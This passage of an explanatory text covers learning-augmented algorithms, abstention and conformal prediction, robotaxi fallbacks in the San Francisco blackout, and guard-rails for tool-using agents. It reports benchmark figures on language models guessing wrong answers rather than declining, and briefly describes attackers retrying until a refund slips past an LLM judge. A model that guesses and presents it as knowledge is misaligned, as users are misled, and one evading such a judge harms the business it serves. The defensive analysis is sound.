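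A million runs usually require a simulator, so the worst runs include only the disasters that the simulator can produce. If the racks in the warehouse simulator cannot fall over, policy Q appears to cause no damage, so its CVaR is zero at every fraction.

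## Using a learned prediction without depending on it

Training for the worst case protects a model only against the cases its designers thought to include. For some decisions, engineers can avoid relying on such a list by starting with a classical algorithm that has a proven limit on how badly it can perform, then using a model's predictions to guide it. Good predictions improve the results, and a proof still limits the harm from bad ones. Computer scientists call these methods algorithms with predictions, or learning-augmented algorithms. They hedge against bad predictions from the start, whereas a backup controller takes over only when danger is near.

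### Three ratios

The methods apply to online problems, in which an algorithm has to act before it knows what will happen next. The usual measure is the competitive ratio. If $\mathrm{ALG}(I)$ is the algorithm's cost on input $I$ and $\mathrm{OPT}(I)$ is the lowest cost possible with perfect foresight, the ratio is

$$\max_I\ \frac{\mathrm{ALG}(I)}{\mathrm{OPT}(I)}.$$

This is a relative of minimax regret that divides by the best possible result instead of subtracting it.

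An algorithm that uses a prediction has two competitive ratios, and lower is better for both. Its consistency is the ratio when the prediction is exactly right, and its robustness is the worst ratio over all predictions, however wrong.

### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs \$1 a day and buying them costs \$100. With perfect foresight, the skier would buy on the first day if the season lasted at least 100 days and otherwise rent. A company faces a similar choice when it can pay for cloud servers as it uses them or reserve them for a year.

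Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This costs as little as possible if the season ends before then. Otherwise the skier pays \$199 instead of the \$100 it would have cost to buy on the first day, so the competitive ratio is 1.99.

Now suppose a model predicts the length of the season. A skier who trusts it blindly buys on the first day if the prediction is at least 100 days and otherwise never buys. This is optimal when the prediction is right. But if the model predicts a short season and the season lasts 10,000 days, the rentals cost \$10,000, or 100 times the optimum. This ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

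In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) add a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where a smaller value means more trust in the prediction. If buying skis costs $b$ times a day's rent, the skier buys on day $\lambda b$ when the model predicts a long season and on day $b/\lambda$ when it predicts a short one. With $b=100$ and $\lambda=0.5$, these are day 50 and day 200.

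| Season | Prediction | Best possible | No forecast | Blind trust | $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | long | \$100 | \$199 | \$100 | \$149 |
| 50 days | long | \$50 | \$50 | \$100 | \$149 |
| 30 days | short | \$30 | \$30 | \$30 | \$30 |
| 300 days | short | \$100 | \$199 | \$300 | \$299 |
| 10,000 days | short | \$100 | \$199 | \$10,000 | \$299 |

In the second row, the hedged rule does worse than blind trust because the skier buys on the last day of the season. But the hedged rule never costs more than three times the optimum, and it costs at most 1.5 times the optimum when the prediction is right.

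The general bounds follow from the same cases. If the model correctly predicts a long season, the skier pays about $\lambda b$ in rent and then $b$ for the skis, which is $1+\lambda$ times the optimum. If the model wrongly predicts a long season, the worst moment for the season to end is the day of the purchase. The optimum is then $\lambda b$, and the ratio is

$$\frac{b+\lambda b}{\lambda b}=1+\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

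If the model wrongly predicts a short season, the skier pays at most $b/\lambda+b$ when the optimum is $b$, which gives the same ratio. The rule's consistency is therefore $1+\lambda$ and its robustness is $1+1/\lambda$.

Most predictions are slightly wrong. If the error is $\eta$ days, Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most

$$\min\left\{1+\frac{1}{\lambda},\ \ 1+\lambda+\frac{\eta}{(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OPT}}\right\}.$$

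For example, if the model predicts 110 days and the season lasts 90, the bound with $\lambda=0.5$ is 1.94. The skier pays \$149 instead of \$90, so the actual ratio is 1.66.

Small prediction errors can do more harm in other problems, such as one-way trading, where a trader exchanges one currency for another at changing rates. According to Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, an algorithm for this problem can have the best possible combination of consistency and robustness and still do badly when the prediction is slightly wrong. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) describes such algorithms as brittle. Designers should therefore ask for a bound on performance when the prediction error is small, as well as bounds for perfect and arbitrarily bad predictions.

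### Why no rule can avoid the trade-off

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, show that no fixed rule for the skier can do better when $b$ is large. Suppose the model predicts a very long season and the rule promises a ratio of at most $1+\lambda$ if this is right. Buying on day $t$ costs $b+t-1$ in total, so the rule has to buy by day $\lambda b+1$. If the season ends on the day of the purchase, the optimum is only $t$, and the ratio is at least

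$$1+\frac{b-1}{\lambda b+1}.$$

With $b=100$ and $\lambda=0.5$, this is 2.94, close to the upper bound of 3. As $b$ grows, it approaches $1+1/\lambda$. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) reports that the same trade-off is the best possible for fixed rules in online vertex cover. In that problem, points in a network must be chosen so that every link touches at least one of them.

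A skier who picks the purchase day at random can get a better trade-off. At a robustness of 3, the best consistency falls from 1.5 to about 1.22. But these figures limit only the expected cost. With $b=100$, the algorithm that roughly achieves them has a 2% chance of buying on the first day after a prediction of a long season. If the season then lasts one day, the skier pays 100 times the optimum. The expected ratio is still only about 3, because the skier usually pays \$1. Randomising therefore makes sense for many small, independent decisions, but it protects poorly against a single ruinous one.

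### How far to trust the model

The mathematics describes the trade-off, but someone has to choose $\lambda$, and so decide how far to trust the model, before knowing whether this particular prediction is right.

A rough calculation can help. Suppose the skier's cost always reaches the relevant bound, and the prediction is right with probability $p$. The average ratio is lower than the 2 that is possible without a forecast only if

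$$p(1+\lambda)+(1-p)\left(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)<2,$$

which simplifies to $p>1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the model has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. With $\lambda=0.1$, it has to be right more than 91% of the time, and a wrong prediction can cost 11 times the optimum.

Real errors often do less harm than this. Kumar and colleagues simulated seasons of 1 to 400 days and added random errors to the forecasts. With $\lambda=0.5$, their fixed rule beat the best randomised algorithm that uses no forecasts, even when the errors had a standard deviation of 200 days. But the forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, so the test doesn't cover a model that consistently underestimates the season's length.

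It is safer to start with the largest acceptable loss. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) explains that a robustness of $r$ allows any purchase day between $b/(r-1)$ and $b(r-1)$. If $b = 100$ and the skier can tolerate paying three times the optimal cost, any day from 50 to 200 is acceptable. The skier can then use the forecast to choose among those days, for example by minimising an average or a CVaR.

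### Caching

A similar problem arises in managing a cache, a small, fast memory that holds $k$ items. If a program requests an item that isn't in the cache, the computer has to fetch it from slower memory, which counts as a miss. If the cache is full, the computer must also evict an item. With perfect predictions, it would evict the one whose next request is furthest in the future.

If future requests are unknown, any fixed eviction rule for a cache of $k$ items can have up to $k$ times as many misses as necessary. The best randomised algorithm reduces this worst-case ratio to $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$, which is about 7.5 for a cache of 1,000 items.

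A model can predict when each item will next be needed, but Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018) show in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* that following it blindly can cause far more cache misses than necessary. Suppose a cache has room for two items, and a program repeats a cycle of one request for A followed by 100 requests alternating between B and C. If the model keeps predicting that A will return almost at once, the computer keeps A and misses all 100 requests for B and C, when two misses per cycle would have been enough. Longer runs of B and C make the ratio of actual to necessary misses arbitrarily large.

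The Predictive Marker algorithm modifies a classical method that marks each item when a program requests it and evicts only unmarked items. Predictive Marker uses the model to choose among the unmarked items. If the program soon requests an evicted item again, the model may have made a mistake. After a chain of about $H_k$ such evictions, the algorithm stops using the model for that chain and evicts unmarked items at random. Its ratio never exceeds $4H_k$, or about 30 for a cache of 1,000 items.

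In a test on check-ins from the social network BrightKite, following the predictions blindly led to 2.05 times as many misses as necessary. The ratio was 1.28 for evicting the least recently used item, a common rule that needs no model, and 1.27 for Predictive Marker. Predictive Marker therefore did slightly better than the common rule while using predictions that were harmful when followed blindly. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii disabled the algorithm's switch to random evictions in these tests, so the results don't show how many misses that protection adds in practice.

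Newer methods interfere less with a good model. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes GUARD, which works alongside an existing learned policy. The computer follows the learned policy until a program requests an item evicted earlier in the same phase. GUARD then protects that item until the next phase and evicts a random item not yet requested in the current phase. With perfect predictions, no such request occurs, so GUARD preserves the model's perfect result. With arbitrary predictions, the ratio is at most $2H_k+2$.

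The team tested GUARD on 13 sets of memory requests from the SPEC CPU2006 benchmark. The learned policy LRB had 28% more misses than necessary without GUARD and 17% more with it, compared with 48% more for the common rule. GUARD helped another learned policy, Parrot, much less, reducing its excess misses from 36% to 34%. A simpler method of switching between Parrot and a classical algorithm did slightly better.

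The benchmark's caches hold 16 items in each section, so GUARD's proven limit is almost nine times the optimum, far above any of these averages. An algorithm with a better limit can still do worse on average. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging*, reduced the limit to $H_k$ plus a constant by allowing the algorithm a small number of predictions, which grows only when recent evictions have worked well. On the same benchmark, using a simple statistical predictor called PLECO, their method had about 25% more misses than necessary, while GUARD had 23% more.

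Learned policies can also fail on ordinary data. *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (2026) reports that LRB and several other learned caches do extremely poorly on short records of requests. The paper's method, S4-FIFO, uses learning only to set the parameters of a simple eviction rule.

### Scheduling and batteries

Kumar and colleagues also apply the idea to a computer running several jobs of unknown length, where the aim is to minimise the sum of the jobs' finishing times. Sharing the processor equally among unfinished jobs gives a sum at most twice the minimum. Running the job with the shortest predicted length first is optimal if the predictions are right, but a very long job wrongly predicted to be short can delay all the others.

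The combined method gives half the processor's time to the job with the shortest predicted length and shares the other half equally among the jobs. Equal sharing at half speed takes at most twice as long, and the work done in the other half can only shorten that time. The total is therefore at most four times the optimum, however wrong the predictions are, and at most 1.5 times with perfect predictions. In simulations with 50 jobs, the method did no worse than equal sharing even when the errors were very large.

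Energy systems often receive a recommended action instead of a forecast. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) describes a controller that simulates both a robust algorithm and the advice, and mixes their decisions. It guarantees a result at most a factor of $1+\epsilon$ worse than following the advice throughout. With $\epsilon=0.1$, if following the advice would have earned \$110, the controller earns at least \$100.

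*Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) uses a similar definition of consistency for buying energy, along with a separate limit relative to the optimum. This definition is practical because advice is rarely perfect. If following the advice would cost \$110 and the optimum is \$100, an algorithm with $\epsilon=0.1$ costs at most $1.1 \times \$110 = \$121$. The separate limit matters when the advice is terrible.

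### Where the guarantee stops

The method needs a good algorithm that works without predictions and a measurable objective to minimize. Many practical systems lack a proven worst-case guarantee. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Autopilot, which uses past workloads to set computing resources. It has sensible safeguards, limiting its settings and changing them gradually, but nobody has proved a competitive ratio for it.

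The usual ratios also leave out the cost of the prediction. If the skier pays \$60 for a correct forecast of a long season, the rule with $\lambda=0.5$ costs \$209 in total, more than the \$199 without a forecast.

Guarantees for separate components may not hold when the components are chained together. Suppose one component's decision raises the lowest possible cost of the next step from \$100 to \$1,000. A second component guaranteed to spend at most three times the optimum can then spend \$3,000, which is 30 times the lowest cost the whole system could have achieved.

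A language model could supply the skier's forecast, and the threefold limit would still hold because the proof holds for any number. Free text is harder to use because it has no standard measure of error, and a model's confidence in its words may not match how likely they are to be right. Zhao and colleagues found no proof that extends these guarantees to a language model's free text.

Competitive ratios are also unsuitable for many physical hazards. With perfect foresight, a self-driving car would hit nobody, so the optimum is zero injuries, and any multiple of zero is zero. An algorithm that could injure someone in such a case therefore has no finite ratio. To get one, the designer would have to include other harms, such as delays, and decide how many minutes of delay count as much as one injury.

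## Declining to decide, and what happens next

The skier has to rent or buy, however poor the forecast is. Many decision systems can instead abstain, which means they make no decision and pass the case to a person or a simpler system. Abstention helps only if the system can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong, and if the person or simpler system can handle those cases in time.

### When to abstain

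Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and passing the case on costs 0.1. If the system's best answer is right with probability $p$, deciding costs $1-p$ on average. This is less than 0.1 only if $p$ is above 0.9, so the system should decide when it is more than 90% sure and abstain otherwise. If passing a case on costs $c$, the system should decide only if

$$\max_y P(y\mid x)>1-c,$$

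where $x$ is the case and $y$ ranges over the possible answers. This is Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters.

When some mistakes cost more than others, the system compares the expected cost of each option. In the earlier example of \$5,000 payments, suppose a clerk catches every fraud and costs \$10 per payment. The expected cost of approving a payment is \$5,000 times the probability of fraud, so the software should approve it only if that probability is below 0.2%. If refusing an honest payment costs \$50, the software should refuse only when the probability of fraud is above 80%, and send payments between these two thresholds to the clerk.

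The threshold for deciding also depends on how often the receiver makes mistakes. If the person in the first example gets 5% of the cases wrong, the expected loss from passing a case on is 0.15, and the threshold falls from 90% to 85%.

### Why the confidence has to be right

Chow's rule needs true probabilities, and a model's stated confidence can be far from them. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in 95% of the cases where it states 95% confidence. If it is right in only 80% of those cases, the system still decides them under the rule, and 1,000 of them cost 200 in errors, when passing them all on would have cost 100. Too little confidence also raises the cost. If the model states 85% confidence but is right 97% of the time, the system passes the cases on, and 1,000 of them cost 100, when deciding them would have cost 30.

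Engineers can correct this by comparing the model's confidence with its results on new data and adjusting the numbers. But a model that is calibrated on average can still be too confident in some conditions. Suppose a car's software identifies objects on the road, and of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, five-sixths come by day and one-sixth at night. If 99% of these daytime answers and 75% of the night-time ones are right, 95% are right overall, even though one in four of those the car acts on at night is wrong.

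### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence to produce a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, even if the model is not calibrated.

Suppose software labels invoices as honest, duplicate or forged, and gives each label a probability. Engineers take $n$ past invoices with known labels and give each a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. If they will accept a list without the correct label in a fraction $\alpha$ of cases, they set the threshold to

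$$\hat q=\text{the }\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest score}.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 19 invoices and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the software lists, for each new invoice, every label with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives a new invoice a 0.92 probability of being honest, 0.05 of being a duplicate and 0.03 of being forged, the list contains only "honest", and the software can approve the payment. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the list contains "honest" and "duplicate", so the invoice goes to a clerk.

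The guarantee holds if the new invoice comes from the same source as the other 19, because its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The list contains the correct label whenever the new score is among the 18 smallest, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. (Ties can only raise this figure.) The guarantee still holds with a poor model, but the lists are longer and more invoices go to the clerk.

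The 90% is an average over all invoices, including those that go to the clerk. Suppose 800 of 1,000 invoices get a single label and the other 200 get longer lists. If the longer lists all contain the correct label, the 100 expected misses all fall among the 800 that the software decides alone, so its error rate on those is 12.5% even though the guarantee holds.

Average coverage can also hide poor coverage for one group. If 95% of invoices come from regular suppliers and 5% from new ones, the lists could contain the correct label for 94% of the regular suppliers' invoices but only 14% of the new suppliers', and overall coverage would still be 90%. Setting a separate threshold for each group would fix this if there are enough past invoices from new suppliers.

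The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 19 invoices in the set, there is about an 8% chance that the resulting threshold will give less than 80% coverage on later invoices. With 1,000, coverage will nearly always be within two or three percentage points of 90%.

All of this assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. If a gang invents a type of forgery that the model rates as only 1% likely to be forged, the list will never include "forged", and coverage for those invoices is zero. The method also doesn't solve the shortage of data on rare failures. A useful threshold needs at least 9 past cases for 90% coverage, 999 for 99.9%, and almost a billion for a miss rate of $10^{-9}$.

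Conformal risk control extends the method from missed labels to other losses. Let $\lambda$ be a caution setting, where a higher value sends more payments to the clerk, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss from fraud that the software would have missed on past payment $i$. This loss must never rise as $\lambda$ rises, and it must never exceed some maximum $B$. To keep the expected loss on the next payment to at most $d$, engineers choose

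$$\hat\lambda=\min\left\{\lambda:\ \frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le d\right\}.$$

The formula adds one imaginary payment with the largest possible loss. Suppose there are 9,999 past payments, $B$ is \$5,000 and $d$ is \$1. The total in the numerator can then be at most \$10,000, including \$5,000 for the imaginary payment, so the company can use the least cautious setting that misses no more than one fraud in its records. With only 999 past payments, the limit would be \$1,000. The imaginary loss alone would exceed that, so even a setting that missed no fraud would not qualify, and the company would have to send every payment to the clerk.

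The guarantee covers only the average loss on data similar to the past data, so the software could still lose \$5,000 on the next payment.

### How often language models guess

A language model that answers open questions can abstain by replying that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. It defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which shows how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines the other 20, its rate is 50%.

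*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's models guessed far less, with rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The test's main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so declining neither raises nor lowers it. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 48. Combined with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Opus answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Opus gave more correct answers, but it was right on only 79% of the questions it answered, compared with 93% for Carbon.

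Even this scoring rewards a lot of guessing. With one point at stake either way, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A threshold of 90%, as in the first example of Chow's rule, would require a penalty of nine points for each wrong answer. If the two models gave the same answers under that penalty, Carbon would score about 18 and Opus about −91. A model that declined every question would score zero. (A model that knew about the penalty might decline more often.)

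Many tests don't penalize wrong answers, so a guess is always worth making. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that such tests encourage developers to build models that attempt every question, though it accepts that in tasks such as coding, an attempt can be useful even if it might fail.

Developers can reduce guessing. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a guessing rate of 88% for Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Those figures come from an older set of questions, so they are only roughly comparable with the newer ones.

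A company that wants a language model to approve payments would need to measure how often it guesses about payments, since a model that declines to answer legal questions when it lacks the knowledge may still guess about a forged invoice. The company can also use a rule outside the model to decide which payments need human review, such as sending every payment to a clerk unless separate software finds a matching order.

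### The San Francisco blackout

Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for passing a case on, but the actual harm rises quickly if nobody is free to take the case. This happened with Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

A substation fire caused an outage that began at 1:09 pm and eventually affected about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Nearly a third of the city lost power, and traffic lights went dark across it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city.

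Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its plan is safe. The worker sends advice rather than driving the car, and the car then normally proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

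Waymo's system worked at first in this outage too, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on Waymo's testimony to the city, more cars sent confirmation requests as the blackout continued into the evening. The requests came faster than the remote staff could answer them, so cars stood and waited. Fortune (2025) describes some stopping in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them.

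Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). Some reports describe these as 1,500 stalled cars, but Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city, so some must have stopped more than once.

The stopped cars then obstructed emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that the cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Recovery crews and others had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two themselves.

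Calling the company did not help much. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Finally, the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets. Waymo suspended its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. It resumed service the next day.

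Each request for help was reasonable on its own. A car that is unsure about a dark intersection should probably ask if the answer comes in a few seconds. The harm came from many cars asking at once, and from what each car did while it waited.

### How many people a fleet needs

If $r$ requests arrive each hour and each takes $t$ minutes, they keep

$$\frac{r\,t}{60}$$

people busy. For example, 1,000 requests an hour at two minutes each occupy 33 people. If the requests are independent, even a very busy hour will rarely bring more than about 1,100, which would occupy 37. But if a blackout makes the cars ask twenty times as often, the requests occupy 667 people.

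Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At two minutes per request, 70 people can answer 2,100 requests an hour. If 20,000 arrived in one hour, 17,900 cars' requests would still be waiting at the end of it, and the last would wait another eight and a half hours. A much smaller excess is enough to cause trouble. At 2,500 requests an hour, the queue would reach 1,200 after three hours, and a new request would wait 34 minutes. (These request rates are hypothetical.)

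Hiring enough staff for the busiest hour would leave most of them idle almost all the time. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper, and Waymo says it has done this by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively".

Chow's rule shows both the benefit and the danger of this change. Suppose a bad crossing has a loss of 1 and a short wait for confirmation has a loss of 0.01. The car should ask for confirmation unless crossing is at least 99% likely to be safe. A half-hour wait that blocks a street might have a loss of 0.05, in which case the car should cross if doing so is at least 95% likely to be safe. That is the right choice for one car, but a fleet that follows this rule takes up to five times the risk per crossing on a night when the streets are dark and unfamiliar. It is therefore much better to give the cars information that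 makes their estimates more accurate than to lower the threshold.

A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers 290 metres in ten seconds, so more staff would not help if it needs advice at that speed. Someone who confirms hundreds of safe crossings in a row may also start approving them out of habit, and the check then adds delay but little protection.

### The minimal risk condition

A car whose decision system gives no answer needs somewhere safe to wait. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, says that a car that can't or shouldn't finish its trip should reach a "minimal risk condition", which is roughly a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A level 4 system has to reach this condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over.

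The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Without one, a developer can apply the term to almost any stop, even one in the middle of an intersection. He had written before the blackout that level 3 may be the more accurate label for a car that waits for remote help by just pausing in a traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not.

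Smith's criticism is persuasive, because the word "minimal" suggests that the car has found the least risky option when it may not have searched for it. The emphasis on crashes is another weakness, because a stationary car that blocks an ambulance could cause a patient's death without touching another vehicle.

However, a floor would be hard to write as a list of places where a vehicle must never stop. Stopping in a traffic lane is usually worse than pulling over, but it is sometimes the only safe choice, as a collision in the same city had shown two years earlier.

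### When moving aside does harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over. The taxi then drove towards the side of the road and dragged her about six metres, seriously injuring her.

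Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most minor collisions. Here it depended on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit and locating the person, which it had just failed to do. Cruise later recalled its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Regulators had already withdrawn its permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

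Waymo's cars should have left the intersections, while Cruise's car should have stayed where it was. A single rule could cover both cases by requiring a car to stay still after any collision that might involve a person, and otherwise to clear the lane only if independent sensors confirm that nothing is under or beside it. Staying still takes priority because a blocked street usually does less harm than a moving car with someone underneath.

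### Freeways

Stopping in a lane is more dangerous on a freeway because the traffic behind needs far more room to stop. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 104 metres from 65. A stopped car that may be a nuisance at the lower speed may cause a fatal crash at the higher one. Moving to another lane or the shoulder can be just as dangerous if it is closed and people are working there.

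Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but construction zones on freeways have been a persistent problem. On 18 May 2026, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled its whole fleet. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zones or entered them by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", according to the recall filing quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). In the second case, a manoeuvre meant to avoid danger would have taken the cars towards the workers.

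The cars returned to freeways in July after a software update, but three of them entered the construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco while the patrol cleared debris from the road, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Several officers had to block the taxi with their cars.

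On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that before the ban is lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

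California imposed the ban because cars kept driving when they should have held back, rather than because they stopped badly. But the same failures make a safe stop harder to design. A car that can't recognise a closed lane can't safely choose that lane as a place to pull over, and ordering it to stop wherever it is could leave it in fast traffic.

The ban is a fallback for the whole fleet, and it suits the problem well because it keeps the cars off the roads where they have repeatedly failed but lets them continue serving city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo extended the restriction to its freeway rides in other states (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). But people can impose a restriction like this only after someone has noticed the problem, so it can't replace a fallback that works within seconds.

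### What a fallback needs

A fallback has to suit its setting. A payment system can usually hold a payment for a day, but a clinic can't go without cooling in August. A car needs several options, such as continuing slowly to the next side street, parking at the kerb or staying still, and rules for choosing between them. Before the car enters an intersection or a tunnel, it should already have a way out that doesn't depend on someone else's answer. A verified backup controller imposes the same condition on each action of a learned policy.

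The fallback must also work without the part that has failed. Cruise's car chose its response using the same faulty account of the collision. Axios reports that the blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks, and several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff. Waymo blames the backlog of requests. Whichever explanation is right, Smith points out that a total loss of wireless communication would have left the cars with no remote help when they seemed to need it most.

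Waymo told the city that the surge in requests for remote help had also delayed answers on its emergency hotline, so the cars' fallback and the emergency services' fallback failed at the same time. A California law now requires operators of driverless cars to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds. Meeting that requirement in a blackout takes separate staff, because people handling thousands of requests can't also answer the phone. Even a quick answer may not be enough, since the fire department says remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car.

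Finally, the fallback has to work when the whole fleet needs it at once. The number of kerbside spaces, tow trucks and remote staff matters as much as the behaviour of each car. Smith noticed that some of Waymo's stopped cars were blocking others, so staff would have had to free them in the right order. Software that treats each car separately can't work out that order.

A company running a fleet can also act before the queue gets long. With 70 operators who each take two minutes per request, a queue of 35 means a wait of about one minute. If the queue grew longer than that, the dispatch software could stop sending cars into the affected area and have those already there finish their trips and park. In San Francisco, Waymo pulled its cars off the streets only after they had disrupted traffic for hours.

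San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their alerts about areas to avoid. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representative would not commit to this but described other changes, including better staffing for major incidents. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to KQED. More staff for blackouts would not have solved that problem, because it involved a single car on an ordinary night for the network.

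Autonomous vehicle safety researchers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings told Insurance Journal that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This makes sense because the strain on a shared fallback depends on the number of cars, and a good record with 50 cars gives little evidence about 1,000. A paper co-written by law professor Matthew Wansley and quoted in Smart Cities Dive proposes that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. A useful exercise for Waymo would send its remote staff simulated requests from 1,000 cars, with part of the phone network switched off, and measure how long each car would be stopped in the road.

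## Limits on language-model agents that use tools

The payment software in the earlier examples could only approve a payment, refuse it or pass it to a clerk. A language-model agent has many more options, which might include issuing a refund, deleting a file or sending an e-mail. It reads a request, writes a tool call (a structured instruction to another program), reads the result and continues until it judges the task finished.

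An e-mail tool accepts any text and any address, so engineers can't list every possible action in advance the way they would for a shield. Companies also write their rules in ordinary language and expect staff to fill the gaps with common sense. Many of the actions can't be reversed the way a car can speed up again after braking too early. For example, nobody can take back an e-mail once the recipient has read it.

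Most tool calls only read information. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that calls that change something, such as cancelling a booking, made up only 14% to 18% of the steps in simulated customer-service tasks. They also compared each run with a correct solution. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled airline customers, each extra or missing state-changing call cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for a read-only call. Part of this difference arises because the test scores the final contents of the database, which read-only calls don't change. Even so, the results suggest concentrating checks on the small share of calls that change something.

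### Judges and fixed checks

A guard-rail for an agent can itself be a language model that reads each proposed call and judges whether it breaks the policy. This is often the only practical way to enforce a rule such as "never send a customer an insulting e-mail". But a judge of this kind offers only a probability. Suppose it catches 99% of fraudulent refunds and an attacker tries 100 times. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one refund gets through is

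$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

If they are not independent, the attacker may find one wording that works and use it again and again.

Ordinary software outside the model can make firmer promises. It can withhold permission to delete files, restrict e-mails to known addresses or cap refunds. A cap of \$500 per refund is weak on its own, because the agent could issue ten refunds of \$499. The software should therefore also keep a running total. If $T$ is the amount already refunded today, $a$ the proposed refund and $L$ the daily limit, it allows the refund only if

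$$T+a\le L.$$

With $L$ at \$2,000, the agent can't refund more than \$2,000 a day, whatever the model writes. A hundred copies could still refund \$200,000 a day unless they share one total.

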